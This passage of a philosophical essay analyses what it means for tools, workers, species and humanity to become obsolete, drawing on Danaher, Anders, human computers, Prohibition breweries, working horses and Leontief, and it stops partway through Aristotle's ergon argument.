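# Can Humans, Institutions or Collectives Become Obsolete? Purpose, Usefulness and Survival after Advanced AI

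## What does it mean to call something obsolete?

Obsolescence is the condition of a thing that has stopped being useful, most often because something around it has changed. *Obsolescence*, an entry in the online construction reference work Designing Buildings, dates the word to the late seventeenth century, when it meant passing out of use. People apply it mainly to tools and machines, such as the slide rule or the floppy disk. Accountants and tax lawyers need a stricter sense, since a firm has to estimate how fast its plant is losing value. Writers on technology also apply the word to people. In *Automation and Utopia*, the philosopher John Danaher (2019) declared that "human obsolescence is imminent". Whether the word can apply to a worker, a parliament or humankind, if machines come to outdo them, depends on what it means for tools and machines, which is less simple than it looks.

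In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence* (2022), Danaher concedes that his earlier work never fully explained the term, and defines obsolescence as the state of "no longer being useful or used". Obsolescence is relative because usefulness can only be measured against some goal or standard. Examining a thing alone also isn't enough to tell whether it is obsolete, because it can become obsolete when what it has to work with changes, even if the thing itself stays the same. His example is a thirty-year-old computer. Its word processor and calculator may still run well enough, but it may not run current software or connect to the internet, and it may be vulnerable to viruses.

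### A relation with five places

"X is obsolete" is like "X is too far away", which is neither true nor false until we know from where and for what. The full judgement has five parts: a *thing* is obsolete for a *purpose*, according to some *person judging*, in a *setting*, by comparison with an *alternative*. Danaher's paper includes the purpose, setting and alternative, and he allows for the person judging when he notes that people sometimes wrongly take someone to be obsolete.

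Many disagreements about obsolescence arise because a claim leaves something unstated, such as who considers the thing obsolete. Despujols (2008), writing for engineers, separates the manufacturer's viewpoint from the user's. For the manufacturer, a product becomes obsolete as customers use it less, until it has no commercial interest left and production stops. Someone who owns a working one may disagree. US tax law specifies the taxpayer's viewpoint. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Obsolescence* (2014), an asset can become "economically useless to the taxpayer" whatever its physical condition, even if another firm could use it.

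Whether something is obsolete depends just as much on its setting. The National Academies' *Technological Obsolescence* notes that people kept using fax machines when more capable technologies were available, and suggests asking what made the fax more attractive to them. A rival technology makes the fax obsolete only if it is better for the user's purposes, and email is no better for reaching an office that has only a fax.

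### The people who were computers

Until the middle of the twentieth century a computer was a person. The Computer History Museum's *When Computers Were Human*, an introduction to the historian David Alan Grier's book of that name, describes computers as workers, not geniuses, who did scientific calculations by hand. Grier's history begins with three French astronomers who worked out the orbit of Halley's Comet around the time of its return in 1758. Computing later became somewhat like factory work. The New Atlantis recounts that managers at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich and the Bureau du Cadastre in Paris broke large problems into simple parts and gave them out to be done by hand. The Mathematical Tables Project, a US government relief scheme begun in 1938, employed 450 clerks to tabulate functions such as logarithms. The trade vanished quickly as ENIAC, an electronic computer built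 in 1945 to calculate artillery tables, and its successors proved faster and "eventually, more reliable", in the words of The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier.

This example fills all five places. The thing is a person's arithmetic, and the purpose is correct figures for science and war. The judges are the laboratories and armed services that paid for the figures, the setting is one where they could get an electronic machine, and the alternative is that machine. The verdict can change if any one of these changes. In 1758 there was no alternative, and for the purpose of teaching a child to add, a person with pen and paper is not obsolete now. That "eventually" matters because, for a while, a laboratory that cared more about reliability than speed had grounds to keep its people. Grier's story closes with UNIVAC, an early electronic computer, projecting the orbit of Halley's Comet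 for 1986. The comet and the purpose were the same as in 1758, and, as Danaher points out, people had not become any worse at arithmetic.

### Three ways to become obsolete

Danaher names three mechanisms of obsolescence. A person's own capacities may decline through accident, illness or age. The standards and goals around the person may change. For example, a Catholic priest's social usefulness is in doubt where the Church is losing influence. Or rivals may improve, so that someone who performs as well as ever is now worse by comparison.

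He classes the human computers as a case of improved rivals, though he has just explained their fate by a rise in the expected standard. Both descriptions are right, because the machines raised the standard by being available. Imagining the rival gone can help distinguish the two. If every electronic computer had failed in 1955, laboratories would presumably have gone back to hiring people. But scientists used to problems with millions of steps would have found a roomful of clerks disappointing, and to that extent the standard itself had changed.

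American tax law offers a clearer case of a changed standard. The V. Loewers Gambrinus Brewery Company had brewed in New York since 1879, in buildings fit for nothing else. By the end of January 1918 it was common knowledge that Prohibition was coming, and it took effect in January 1920. The company wanted to deduct the remaining cost of the buildings, $153,932.18, as obsolescence. The government replied that Congress had never meant to compensate brewers for Prohibition. In *V. Loewers Gambrinus Brewery Company v. Anderson* (1931), the US Supreme Court sided with the brewer because the statute's wording covered obsolescence "from whatever cause". The buildings had become obsolete because making beer was no longer a lawful business, not because they had deteriorated or a better brewery had been built.

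The company did go on using the buildings a little, for drinks with no more than half a per cent of alcohol. That looks awkward for a definition that runs "no longer being useful or used", until one fills in the purpose. For making ordinary beer the buildings were neither useful nor used; for making the weak kind they were slightly both. (Disuse alone is not enough, either. A fire extinguisher that has hung on a wall for five years has done nothing, and nobody calls it obsolete.)

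Economists have names for this difference. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians, follows Diewert and Wykoff in calling obsolescence "embodied" when it comes with improved models and "disembodied" when demand shifts, which can happen without any new model. The manual's examples of a change in economic conditions include a machine that burns too much energy once energy prices rise, and a coal mine whose coal has become uncompetitive. So the alternative in the fifth place can be a better thing of the same kind, something quite different, or simply doing without.

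| Place | Human computers, about 1955 | Brewery buildings, 1920 | Home computer, thirty years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | People's arithmetic by hand | Buildings made for brewing | The machine |
| Purpose | Correct figures for science and war | Making beer for sale | The owner's present tasks |
| Person judging | Whoever paid for the figures | The company, then the courts | The owner |
| Setting | Electronic machines within reach | National Prohibition | Current software and networks |
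| Alternative | An electronic computer | No beer | A newer model |

### Worn out, or never any good

Decline is the doubtful mechanism on Danaher's list. Lawyers and economists mostly leave it out, and do so deliberately. The US Supreme Court's *United States Cartridge Co v. United States* (1932) concerned munitions buildings that were built in 1914 and lost their use at the Armistice. Its list of causes of obsolescence includes changes in the art, loss of trade and prohibitory laws, all "apart from physical deterioration". The Court repeated the list in a later opinion, but disclaimed any comprehensive definition.

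Marx had drawn the same distinction in the nineteenth century, in *Capital Volume One*. Machines wear out physically, either through use, as coins do, or through disuse, as a sword rusts in its scabbard. They also suffer what Marx called "moral depreciation". A machine, however "young and full of life", loses value when someone can make the same machine more cheaply or when a better one competes with it. Marx's term is a little wider than obsolescence. If a mill owner's loom would now cost half as much to buy, he has lost wealth, but the loom weaves as well as before and he has no reason to replace it.

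Designing Buildings, however, lists physical deterioration among the causes of obsolescence, so at least one trade uses the word as Danaher does. He includes deterioration because he sees human obsolescence as a mismatch between what a person can do and what the surrounding society demands. That mismatch can arise because the person's abilities decline or because society's demands change, and the person shut out may not much care which.

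Wearing out and becoming obsolete have different remedies, though, which seems a good reason to keep the words apart. A thing is worn out if restoring it to its original condition would make it useful again, and obsolete if it would not. A surgeon whose hands shake could go back to work if she were cured, whereas a human computer in 1955 had nothing to be cured of. Some cases are mixed, as when an owner scraps a worn machine because new ones have become cheaper than the repair. But decline alone does not make something obsolete. Danaher has to warn readers that he uses old age and disability as examples in a value-neutral spirit, and he agrees with the protest that old and disabled people are not obsolete. He would not need the warning if he used the word in this narrower sense.

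He also allows that a thing might be "obsolete simpliciter", meaning obsolete without ever having become so, because it never could meet the standard. This fits poorly with the "no longer" in his definition, and it makes the term far too broad, covering things we already call "useless". A teaspoon has never been able to carry passengers across the Atlantic. If that made it obsolete for the purpose, nearly everything would be obsolete for nearly every purpose.

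A better case for the idea comes from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines. He told of new machines that people scrapped before they were finished, because a newer machine had already appeared. No one ever used those machines, yet "obsolete" is exactly right for them. They differ from the teaspoon because machines of their design had been worth building when the work began. The "no longer" requires that the design was once useful, not that the particular machine ever ran.

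### Neighbouring words

Several other words are close in meaning to "obsolete", and arguments about people and machines often switch between them. *Broken* is the easiest to distinguish. A phone that falls into a river on the day it was bought is broken but still up to date. Something is *redundant* if the job could be done without it, given what else is available. Organisers of hand computation often had two teams do the same sum independently to catch errors. Either team was redundant, because the other could have produced the answer alone, but the duplication made both useful.

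To be *outcompeted* is to lose to a rival, and a rival can win without being more useful. A bookshop may close because a competitor sells below cost for a year, even though customers still prefer the bookshop. The brewery is the opposite case, since no competitor had beaten it.

Chess is a harder example because computers really are better at it than humans. Danaher writes that, strictly speaking, humans are obsolete at chess, and shortly afterwards that the idea of obsolescence "simply makes no sense" when applied to games. The two statements are consistent once the purpose is specified. A human player is obsolete for finding the strongest move, but human tournaments remain popular because most people play chess for other reasons.

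Obsolescence concerns a thing's *instrumental value*, the value it has as a means to something else, rather than its *final value*, the value it has for its own sake. (Danaher calls the second "intrinsic" value.) An employer values work mainly as a means to profit and will drop it when a better means becomes available. People play chess or keep up a friendship largely for its own sake, so a machine that plays chess better is no substitute for playing. Most activities, as Danaher says, have both kinds of value, so an activity that is obsolete as a means may still be worth doing for its own sake. A cabinetmaker who has lost her trade to factories can still love making cabinets, but she has still lost her income.

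*Disempowered* people have lost influence over the decisions that shape their lives, but they may still be useful. Farmers in a conquered province may matter more to the state than ever because they feed the conqueror's army, yet have no say in how they are governed. Obsolete people may also keep some influence, as when a pensioner whose trade no longer exists is obsolete to every employer but can still vote.

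*Extinct* means that none are left. The dodo is extinct whether or not anyone had a use for it or anything replaced it. Danaher adds in a footnote that death "presumably" does not count as a case of obsolescence, "since one must still exist in order to count as obsolescent". There is some reason for the caution, because people would still be right to call the telegraph obsolete if someone destroyed every remaining telegraph key.

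The puzzle goes away if we separate a type, meaning a kind or design, from its instances, the particular objects of that kind. The footnote is true of instances, since a melted telegraph key is gone rather than obsolete. But the type outlasts its last instance, because the drawings survive and anyone could build another. Calling the type obsolete means that nobody has a reason to build one for sending messages.

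A type can also be obsolete while some of its surviving instances are not. Engineers Ireland's *The Ecodesign Directive and the automation obituaries* describes the control panels and displays of GE Fanuc, a joint venture that General Electric and the Japanese firm FANUC wound up in 2009. The product line is obsolete, but specialist dealers track down parts, some still in perfect condition, and a working spare is not obsolete for a factory that still runs on that equipment.

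The occupation once called "computer" was a type in this sense, and employers stopped having a reason to train anyone for it. The people who did the work were always more than instances of that type. The Computer History Museum suggests that some of them might have become scientists in other circumstances. The footnote matters more when applied to humankind. If everyone died, nobody would be left to be obsolete. The word could then apply only to the type, and only in the judgment of some survivor that had once had a use for people and now saw no reason to make more of them.

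## Does calling something obsolete presuppose a purpose?

In each case so far, somebody wanted something: correct figures, beer to sell, a computer that runs current software. A short argument suggests this is not a coincidence.

1. To call a thing obsolete is to say that it has stopped being useful.
2. Nothing is useful in general. A thing is useful for some end.
3. So anyone who calls a thing obsolete is assuming an end for it.

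The argument matters because people disagree about whether human beings have a purpose. If they have none, calling humanity obsolete seems senseless rather than false, an objection Danaher takes up. The argument starts from his definition, but he applies the term more loosely in two ways. He includes things that are merely no longer *used*, and we can notice that a thing has gone out of use without knowing what it is for. He also allows a standard in place of a goal, and a thing can fall short of a standard without frustrating anyone's goal.

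### Words, theories, organs and rivals

Dictionaries call *overmorrow*, an English word for the day after tomorrow, obsolete, although it would still be useful. English has no other single word with that meaning, and German speakers use their equivalent all the time. Lexicographers apply the label based on evidence of use. In Merriam-Webster's dictionaries, it means that the editors know of no use since 1755, the year of Samuel Johnson's dictionary. *Overmorrow* is now useless for making oneself understood because people stopped using it, but lexicographers don't check for uselessness. The dictionary label therefore assumes only disuse. The same editors apply this special sense of "obsolete" to words and not to the things they name, so *farthingale* is a current word even though the skirt support it names is obsolete.

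A scientific theory needs more than disuse to become obsolete. Many eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought burning bodies gave off, until Lavoisier explained it by oxygen. The phlogiston theory was as false in 1750 as in 1800, so "obsolete" cannot mean "no longer true" here. The theory became obsolete because a rival did better by the standards that the practice of chemistry sets for theories, such as agreement with measured weights. It is superseded even for a chemist who cares only about his salary and not about the truth.

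Newton's theory of gravity shows how a practice's standard can differ from a user's aim. Einstein's general relativity superseded it as the most accurate account of gravity after 1915, but engineers still plan most space flights with Newton's equations because the errors are usually too small to matter. One can still defend the argument by saying that physicists as a body aim at accuracy, but then the aim belongs to a practice, and perhaps to no single person in it.

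With vestigial organs, not even a practice set the standard. Some populations of the Mexican tetra, a small fish, live in dark caves and have lost their eyes, though their embryos still begin to form them. Zoologists who call such an eye vestigial mean that sight helped the fish's ancestors to survive and breed, and doesn't help fish in the dark. They assume a function, in the sense of an effect that natural selection favoured, without supposing that anyone intended it. Vestigial organs aren't always useless, either. A whale's hip bones no longer support legs, but they anchor muscles that control the genitals. (Taxonomists also have a use of "obsolete" that assumes less still. If they write that an insect's wings are obsolete, they mean that the wings are tiny or indistinct compared with those of its relatives.)

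The remaining case is a competitor that loses its market. Sony's Betamax video format lost to a rival format, VHS, in the 1980s. We can say that it lost without assuming any purpose. A Betamax recorder could still tape a television programme as well as before, but once shops stopped stocking Betamax tapes, it became obsolete for people who wanted to hire films. The defeat therefore helped to cause the obsolescence, but only the claim of obsolescence depends on what viewers wanted.

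The argument therefore holds if "end" covers any measure of success that a thing once met, whoever or whatever supplied it, but not if an end must be something that somebody wants. The dictionary label is an exception on either reading, but a harmless one, because people who worry about human obsolescence do not have that sense of the word in mind.

### Where an end can come from

Philosophers disagree about what makes a thing *for* something, and their answers lead to different verdicts on the same object, such as a typewriter.

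On the simplest view, a thing is for whatever its designer meant it to do. Christopher Latham Sholes and two colleagues patented a typewriter in 1868, intending it to print letters on paper at the touch of a key. A computer with a printer does that better, so on this view the typewriter is obsolete. But designers have no special authority over how people later use their inventions, and the view can't explain what hip bones are for, since nobody designed them.

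The answer may be the opposite if we judge by a user's aim. Some American prisons keep computers away from inmates but let them buy typewriters with transparent cases, which make it hard to hide anything inside. For a prisoner typing an appeal, the typewriter isn't obsolete. For a café owner who displays an old typewriter as decoration, it will never be obsolete for that purpose, because she likes it for its age. If ends come only from users' aims, each user has their own verdict, and none outranks the others.

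In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed an account meant to cover both organs and tools. The function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood. They also make a thumping sound, but that isn't why they are there, so it isn't their function. Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), developed this kind of account into a theory about copying. Roughly, a thing's function is what its ancestors did that helps to explain why more of them came to exist. A deformed heart that can't pump is still for pumping, because its ancestors pumped. Similarly, sperm are for fertilising eggs, even though most never do.

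Manufacturers kept copying typewriters for about a century because the machines produced quick, legible text. On an account like Millikan's, that is what any typewriter is for, including the one in the café, whatever its owner thinks. But whether the typewriter is obsolete also depends on whether producing text is still a reason to build more of them, and it mostly isn't. Phone makers still copy the keyboard layout for people who already know where the letters are.

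If any ancestor's success counts towards a trait's function, however remote the ancestor, the cave fish's eye is still for seeing, and nothing marks it as a vestige. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) ties functions to recent selection instead, so an organ can lose a function it once had. Judging something obsolete seems to require looking at both the distant past, to establish what it was for, and the recent past, to establish that it no longer has that function.

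In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins defined a part's function, without reference to its history, as what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system that we want to explain. In a 1960 office, a typewriter helped turn a spoken message into a letter that a clerk could post and file. In most offices now it contributes nothing, though in a museum it may help bring in visitors. Whether the typewriter has a function, and which one, therefore depends on the system and capacity the investigator picks.

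Millikan objected, in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), that on Cummins's account clouds have the function of making rain in the water cycle, even though clouds have no purpose. Whether or not this objection succeeds, the example shows that something needs more than a causal role to become obsolete. If the climate shifted and a bank of clouds stopped feeding a river, hydrologists would record the change, but they wouldn't call the clouds obsolete. A farmer who had relied on the river might come closer to calling them that, because he had a use for the rain. A part that stops contributing to a system becomes less useful only if the system, or someone in it, can do well or badly.

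### Purposes of one's own

A typewriter has only the purposes people give it, whereas a person also has purposes of their own. A waiter's assigned purpose in a restaurant is to bring the food, but his own purposes may include paying for his daughter's schooling. If the owner installs a conveyor belt to bring the food, the waiter becomes obsolete for the restaurant's purpose, but he still has his daughter's schooling to pay for.

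Danaher answers the objection that humans serve no purposes by arguing that workers have become obsolete for particular tasks many times, so the idea of human obsolescence must make sense. He doubts only that people could become obsolete for every purpose. He argues that this view assumes humans serve a finite number of purposes, which could run out, whereas people keep finding new activities and sources of meaning.

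Danaher is right about particular tasks, but the rest of his reply conflates having a purpose with serving one. Someone who finds an activity worthwhile has a purpose, but they serve a purpose only if they are a means to it. A retired miner who takes up birdwatching has found something worth doing, but need not have become useful to anybody. The endless variety of things people enjoy is a good reason to think that they will not run out of purposes of their own, but it does not ensure that anyone else will still have a use for them. He comes close to granting this when he allows that a society built around work might adapt too slowly and leave some people generally obsolete in practice.

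Something can become obsolete without having a built-in purpose, contrary to the objection. A limestone cave isn't for anything, but if a cheesemaker ripens her cheese in one for thirty years and then buys a refrigerated room, the cave is obsolete for her business. In the same way, "humanity is obsolete" can make sense even if humanity has no purpose, but the claim is incomplete until the speaker says whose purpose he has in mind.

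When a cheesemaker who calls a cave obsolete adds that he means for ripening cheese, his claim implies much less about the cave's value than it first seemed to. The cave is no longer useful to him for that purpose, but it may be as beautiful as ever, and bats may still depend on it. The gap between losing a use and losing value is wider for people, because they have ends of their own by which they can judge the cheesemaker in turn.

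Being useless for someone else's purpose can even benefit a person. Danaher imagines a fit young man in Nazi Germany who would feel enormous pressure to contribute to the regime's military and genocidal aims even if he did not share them. An older or less fit man might have more freedom to resist and live a decent life, because others would regard him as obsolete for those aims. Danaher also cites the eighteenth-century writer Marie Thérèse de Lambert, who thought that old age frees people from living for the opinion of others. He applies this to women who have passed the age at which men judge them by their looks.

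Danaher's Nazi example explicitly assumes that the regime does not see the unfit man as an enemy and kill him. But between January 1940 and August 1941, the regime gassed more than 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes, and doctors chose the victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do. The regime could also find a use for an older man later. In the autumn of 1944, when it was short of soldiers, it called up men between sixteen and sixty who were not already serving, including many whom the army had earlier passed over.

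Danaher's point about value is still sound. The regime's purposes were evil, and being useless for them did not make a man's life worth less. But an assigned purpose can still determine what happens to a person if whoever assigned it has power over him, even when it is a worthless measure of him.

### Günther Anders and Promethean shame

In these examples one party judges another, but the German-born philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) described people who judge themselves obsolete. He published the first volume of *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* in 1956. Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) dates its first English translation to December 2025. Pollman points out in *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* that "antiquatedness" would be a more literal translation of the title than "obsolescence". The difference matters because an antiquated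 thing has fallen behind its time but may still be needed.

The book opens with what Anders called *Promethean shame*, after the Titan who stole fire for humankind. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of things they have made. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents* stresses that a person can feel this shame with no other human or god looking on, though shame usually involves the thought of being watched. The ashamed person wishes to be like the machine, which people can repair or replace, and regrets having been born rather than made. Fuchs, in *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology*, quotes Anders's description of it as "shame at not being a thing". Anders pictures such people as deserters to the camp of the machines.

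Some of this does fit the definition of obsolescence. *On the Soul and Its Discontents* illustrates the shame with Charlie Chaplin's film *Modern Times* (1936), in which a factory worker can't keep up with an assembly line and falls into the machinery. A worker too slow for the line may really be obsolete for it. But somebody decides how fast the line runs, and in the film the boss orders it faster. *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* (Dawsey, 2026) makes a related complaint from the left. Anders claimed that workers had adapted so far to industry that they yearned to overcome their bodies' limits to meet its demands. He traced this to mechanisation, and Dawsey asks where capital and the pursuit of profit fit into that explanation. If the employer sets the pace, the employer has assigned the standard by which the worker feels inadequate, and the machine is only the means of enforcing it.

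Other parts of the shame have nothing to do with lost usefulness. *Promethean Shame as the Hidden Instrumentum Redemptionis Humanae* links the feeling to people's discovery that they did not cause themselves. But no one has ever caused himself, so this is not a standard that people used to meet. Another part of the shame is the wish to be replaceable. Being replaceable is a virtue in a light bulb, because someone who wants light doesn't mind which bulb gives it. A woman who wishes she were replaceable in that way is judging herself by a standard for things that are valuable only for what others get out of them, though she has ends of her own.

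So Promethean shame mostly involves choosing the wrong standard. It resembles what Danaher calls *perceived obsolescence*, in which people believe themselves obsolete, or others believe it of them, whether or not they are. An old man whom others wrongly think incapable of a job can prove them wrong by doing it. But Anders's ashamed people may be right that the machine is faster and more exact. Their mistake is to think that speed and exactness measure their worth, and performing better won't correct that.

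Anders would probably have agreed. He was describing a sickness, not recommending the machine's standard. Bolin (2024), in *Unworldliness*, reads the shame as a symptom more than an emotion, and Fuchs takes the desertion to the machines as an ideology in which things appear free and people unfree. Anders's story about General Douglas MacArthur shows how someone can change the standard without announcing it. In Political Theology Network's version, MacArthur's strategic decisions in the Korean War passed to an "electronic brain". Fuchs reports Anders's complaint that the machine could take only easily quantified data, so questions about the annihilation of human lives became figures of profit and loss. Whatever actually happened in Korea, such a machine makes a general obsolete only if his purpose was just to do the calculations, and not also to judge whether the deaths were justified.

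Some readers also find a forecast of displacement in Anders. *Utopia Inverted* (Thesis Eleven, 2019) credits him with sketching how AI might reduce the human being to a component at best and a relic at worst. That would be obsolescence in the ordinary sense, but it is a separate claim from the one about shame. A pianist can feel ashamed beside a machine that never misses a note, even if the concert hall still books her instead.

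Anders's view also leaves unclear who could call humanity obsolete. *Promethean Speculations*, an essay from Political Theology Network, notes that people usually call a thing obsolete when it has ceased to serve human ends, whereas "the obsolescence of the human" evokes a world that has no use for the being that made it. Anders also denied that human beings ever had a fixed purpose. In a creation myth he wrote for his novel *The Molussian Catacomb*, the gods finish a world in which every creature follows its purpose, grow bored, and add one more that they have kneaded but not baked. This creature is superfluous from the start, but it is not yet obsolete, because it was never given a purpose it could lose. A world doesn't have uses for anything, so unless the machines have aims, only people can judge humanity obsolete, whether they are judging each other or themselves.

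Anders's better candidate for obsolescence is the human imagination. He described a *Promethean gap* between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. In a passage that Dawsey quotes, he wrote that we can make hydrogen bombs "but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences". Someone who throws a spear can picture roughly what it will do. Imagination hasn't declined since people relied on spears, but it is no longer good enough for them to know what they are doing, and knowing that is a purpose of their own. Even so, "antiquated" describes imagination better than "obsolete", because people still need it. Anders called for new exercises, modelled on those that Ignatius of Loyola devised for the Jesuits, to train the soul to comprehend what people can do, and this training would be pointless if people no longer needed the faculty.

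## Can a species become obsolete, including our own?

A world may have no use for anything, but ecologists describe species as having roles and call some of them redundant. They don't mean that each species has a job that a better one could take, which would imply that people could lose theirs. The horse is the clearest case of a species that had a job and lost it, and people gave it that job.

### Traits, roles and extinction

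Earthworms loosen soil, which helps plants grow. But on accounts that base function on history, like Wright's and Millikan's, loosening soil isn't what earthworms are for. Worms that burrowed well found more food and escaped more birds, so they left more young. That explains why worms have the muscles and bristles they burrow with, and it gives those parts a function. The benefit to plants explains little or nothing about why there are worms. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Darwin wrote that proof that any part of one species had formed for the exclusive good of another would annihilate his theory.

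Functions of this sort belong to traits because natural selection works mainly by favouring some variants within a population over others. A whole species could have such a function only if something kept propagating the species because of what it does. Leafcutter ants come close to doing this with the fungus they eat. They grow it on chewed leaves, and a young queen carries a piece with her when she leaves to found a nest. The fungus still exists largely because it feeds ants, so feeding ants may well be its function.

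Veal (2017), in *'Life is Meaningless.' Compared to What?*, thinks it absurd to ask what a species is for. He asks "What are penguins for?" and finds the same question about human beings no better. He is answering the philosopher James Tartaglia, who holds that the real question about the meaning of life is whether the human species has a purpose. Tartaglia thinks the purpose would have to come from something beyond the physical universe, and he concludes that humans have no such purpose. Neither of them expects biology to supply one. Veal's question works less well for animals that people breed, though, since carthorses, for example, are for pulling carts.

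To ecologists, a species' role is what it eats, what eats it, and how it affects the soil, water and other species around it. The English ecologist Charles Elton wrote in 1927 that an ecologist who sees a badger should think of its place in the community, as if he had said "there goes the vicar". The comparison is slightly misleading, because nobody appointed the badger, while somebody appoints a vicar and can complain if he neglects the parish. The badger has a function only in Cummins's sense, as clouds do.

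Ecologists call a species functionally redundant if other species would perform its ecological functions in its absence. A blight that appeared in New York in 1904 killed nearly all of America's chestnut trees, several billion of them, within about fifty years. Oaks and other trees grew up in the gaps, and the forests kept shading streams and holding soil. In that respect the chestnut was redundant, although people and animals that ate chestnuts lost a major source of food.

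Redundancy can also run out. Fish and long-spined sea urchins both used to graze the seaweed on Jamaica's coral reefs. Fishermen took most of the fish, and for a time the urchins kept the seaweed down almost alone. In 1983 a disease killed nearly all the urchins. Seaweed spread over the reefs, hurricanes added to the damage, and living coral fell from about half of the reef in the late 1970s to less than a twentieth in the early 1990s. The fish had been redundant in the same way as a second team of human computers, and worth having for the same reason.

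A redundant species isn't obsolete. Fish, like clouds, are useful or useless only to somebody with an aim, such as a diving school that needs live coral to attract customers.

Extinction doesn't show that a species failed at a purpose either. Large dinosaurs had flourished for well over a hundred million years, and had neither deteriorated nor been outdone by a rival, when an asteroid struck about 66 million years ago. A species that dies out because it loses to a competitor is correctly called "outcompeted", as Betamax was.

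Steller's sea cow died out because it was useful to hunters. The naturalist Georg Steller described this huge relative of the manatee in 1741, after a shipwreck in the Bering Sea. Fur hunters who came later found that one animal could feed a crew for weeks, and by about 1768 the hunters had killed them all.

### The working horse

Horses differ from earthworms and sea cows because people bred them for work. Breeders of the Shire and the Percheron chose heavy animals that could haul, so on Millikan's account those heavy frames are for hauling.

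Steam engines did not make horses obsolete at first. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses still had to take them to and from the station, and farms needed horses to open up new land. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 20 million. The number on farms alone peaked at about 26 million in the years after 1915. Feeding them took roughly a quarter of the country's cropland.

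Cars and tractors then replaced working horses within a human lifetime. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900 and about 23 million in 1930. New York's last horse-drawn streetcar ran in 1917. Farmers switched more slowly because early tractors were expensive and clumsy, but they had about 250,000 tractors in 1920 and more than 4.5 million in 1960. Over the same period, the number of horses and mules on farms fell from about 26 million to about 3 million.

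Whether the horse was obsolete depended on the circumstances, as it does for a fax machine. During the Depression of the 1930s, Canadians who could no longer afford petrol took the engines out of their cars and hitched the cars to horses. They called these vehicles Bennett buggies, after their prime minister. Many Amish farmers in the United States still plough with horses because their churches do not allow tractors in the fields.

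Becoming obsolete had mixed results for horses. Farmers who bought tractors could at first sell their horses to neighbours who didn't have one. Once the neighbours had tractors too, some horses went to slaughter, and in the 1920s an Illinois company began canning their meat as dog food. But horse numbers fell mostly because farmers stopped breeding replacements. The Suffolk Punch, a breed developed for ploughing the heavy clay of eastern England, nearly vanished, with only nine foals registered in 1966. Thoroughbreds did much better because people still wanted to race them.

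Horses became obsolete for farm work and haulage, but the species was never close to extinction, because people had other reasons to keep them. Americans now keep nearly seven million horses, mostly for riding, showing and racing, and there are about 60 million worldwide. Since 1971 a federal law has protected the wild horses of the American West, which do no work for people.

A horse that spends its days in a field instead of pulling a plough has lost nothing it was trying to achieve, provided that somebody still feeds it, because hauling was never its own purpose. But its owner no longer has the main reason for feeding it.

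### Leontief's comparison with workers

The economist Wassily Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, used the horse to show why productivity, usually calculated as output per worker, is a common but flawed measure of how well workers are doing. Suppose a county brings in the same harvest every year with a hundred horses, then fifty, then ten, as tractors take over more of the work. The harvest per horse rises tenfold, so the horses look more productive even as farmers get rid of them. Leontief made the same point about telephone operators. A million long-distance calls had needed several thousand operators thirty years earlier, but only a few dozen by 1979. He wrote that calls per operator would become infinite when the last operator lost her job.

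In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), Leontief predicted that people's role as the most important factor in production would decline, just as the role of horses in farming had declined until tractors replaced them altogether. Economists dispute whether the comparison holds, because even a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can have a comparative advantage in something.

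Leontief was at least too early. In 2019, forty years after he warned that technological unemployment was about to turn "virulent", the American unemployment rate fell to about 3.5 per cent, its lowest in half a century. But this is weaker evidence against him than it looks, because the number of American horses was also still rising sixty years after the railways came. Anyone judging by the railways in 1900 would have wrongly concluded that machines would not replace horses.

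Leontief himself wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses," adding that they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted them to use the vote to share out the remaining work. The average week in American manufacturing had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s, then stopped falling. He thought the shorter week had absorbed much of the labour that machines saved, and he proposed that government start reducing hours again and support family incomes while hours fell.

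People also own property. The farmer owned both the horse and the tractor that replaced it, so he kept everything the tractor saved. A worker who owns shares in the company that replaces her gets some of the saving back. But this protects people in proportion to what they own, and someone who has only her labour to sell is closer to the horse's position.

The economy's need for consumers may not keep people from becoming obsolete as horses did, though some claim it will, because businesses need customers with money. Horses ate the crops from a quarter of the cropland, but that did not save them, because their owners did the buying. People choose and pay for what they consume, but someone who has lost her wages and has no other income can't buy much. Businesses can do without her if a few rich owners or other firms buy what the machines make.

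For judging obsolescence, the most important difference between people and horses is that people set purposes. Horses became obsolete for ends that farmers and hauliers had chosen, whereas people choose many of the ends by which they would be judged. As workers, people may resemble the horse, but as citizens, owners and parents they are more like the farmer, who did not become obsolete by his own standards when he bought a tractor. How reassuring this is depends on who gets to act on their purposes. Horses have preferences too, such as for grass and company, but these had little effect on how many foals breeders wanted.

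### Aristotle's characteristic activity

The horse became obsolete for somebody's purpose. Humankind could become obsolete in a comparable way only if it had a purpose that something else could fulfil instead. Whether something else could fulfil it depends on whether the purpose is to get something done or to have somebody in particular do it. A father who wants clean dishes can use a dishwasher, but if he wants his daughter to learn to wash dishes, only she can fulfil that purpose.

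In the first book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gave the most influential argument that human beings have a characteristic activity, or *ergon*. It runs roughly as follows.

1. If a thing has a characteristic activity, its good lies in doing that activity well, as a flute player's good lies in playing well.
2. Carpenters and tanners have characteristic activities, and so do eyes, hands and feet. It would be strange if a human being had none.
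3. It can't be merely staying alive, which plants do too, or perceiving, which people share with horses and oxen.
4. What remains is activity that involves reason. So the human good is to exercise reason well over a complete life.

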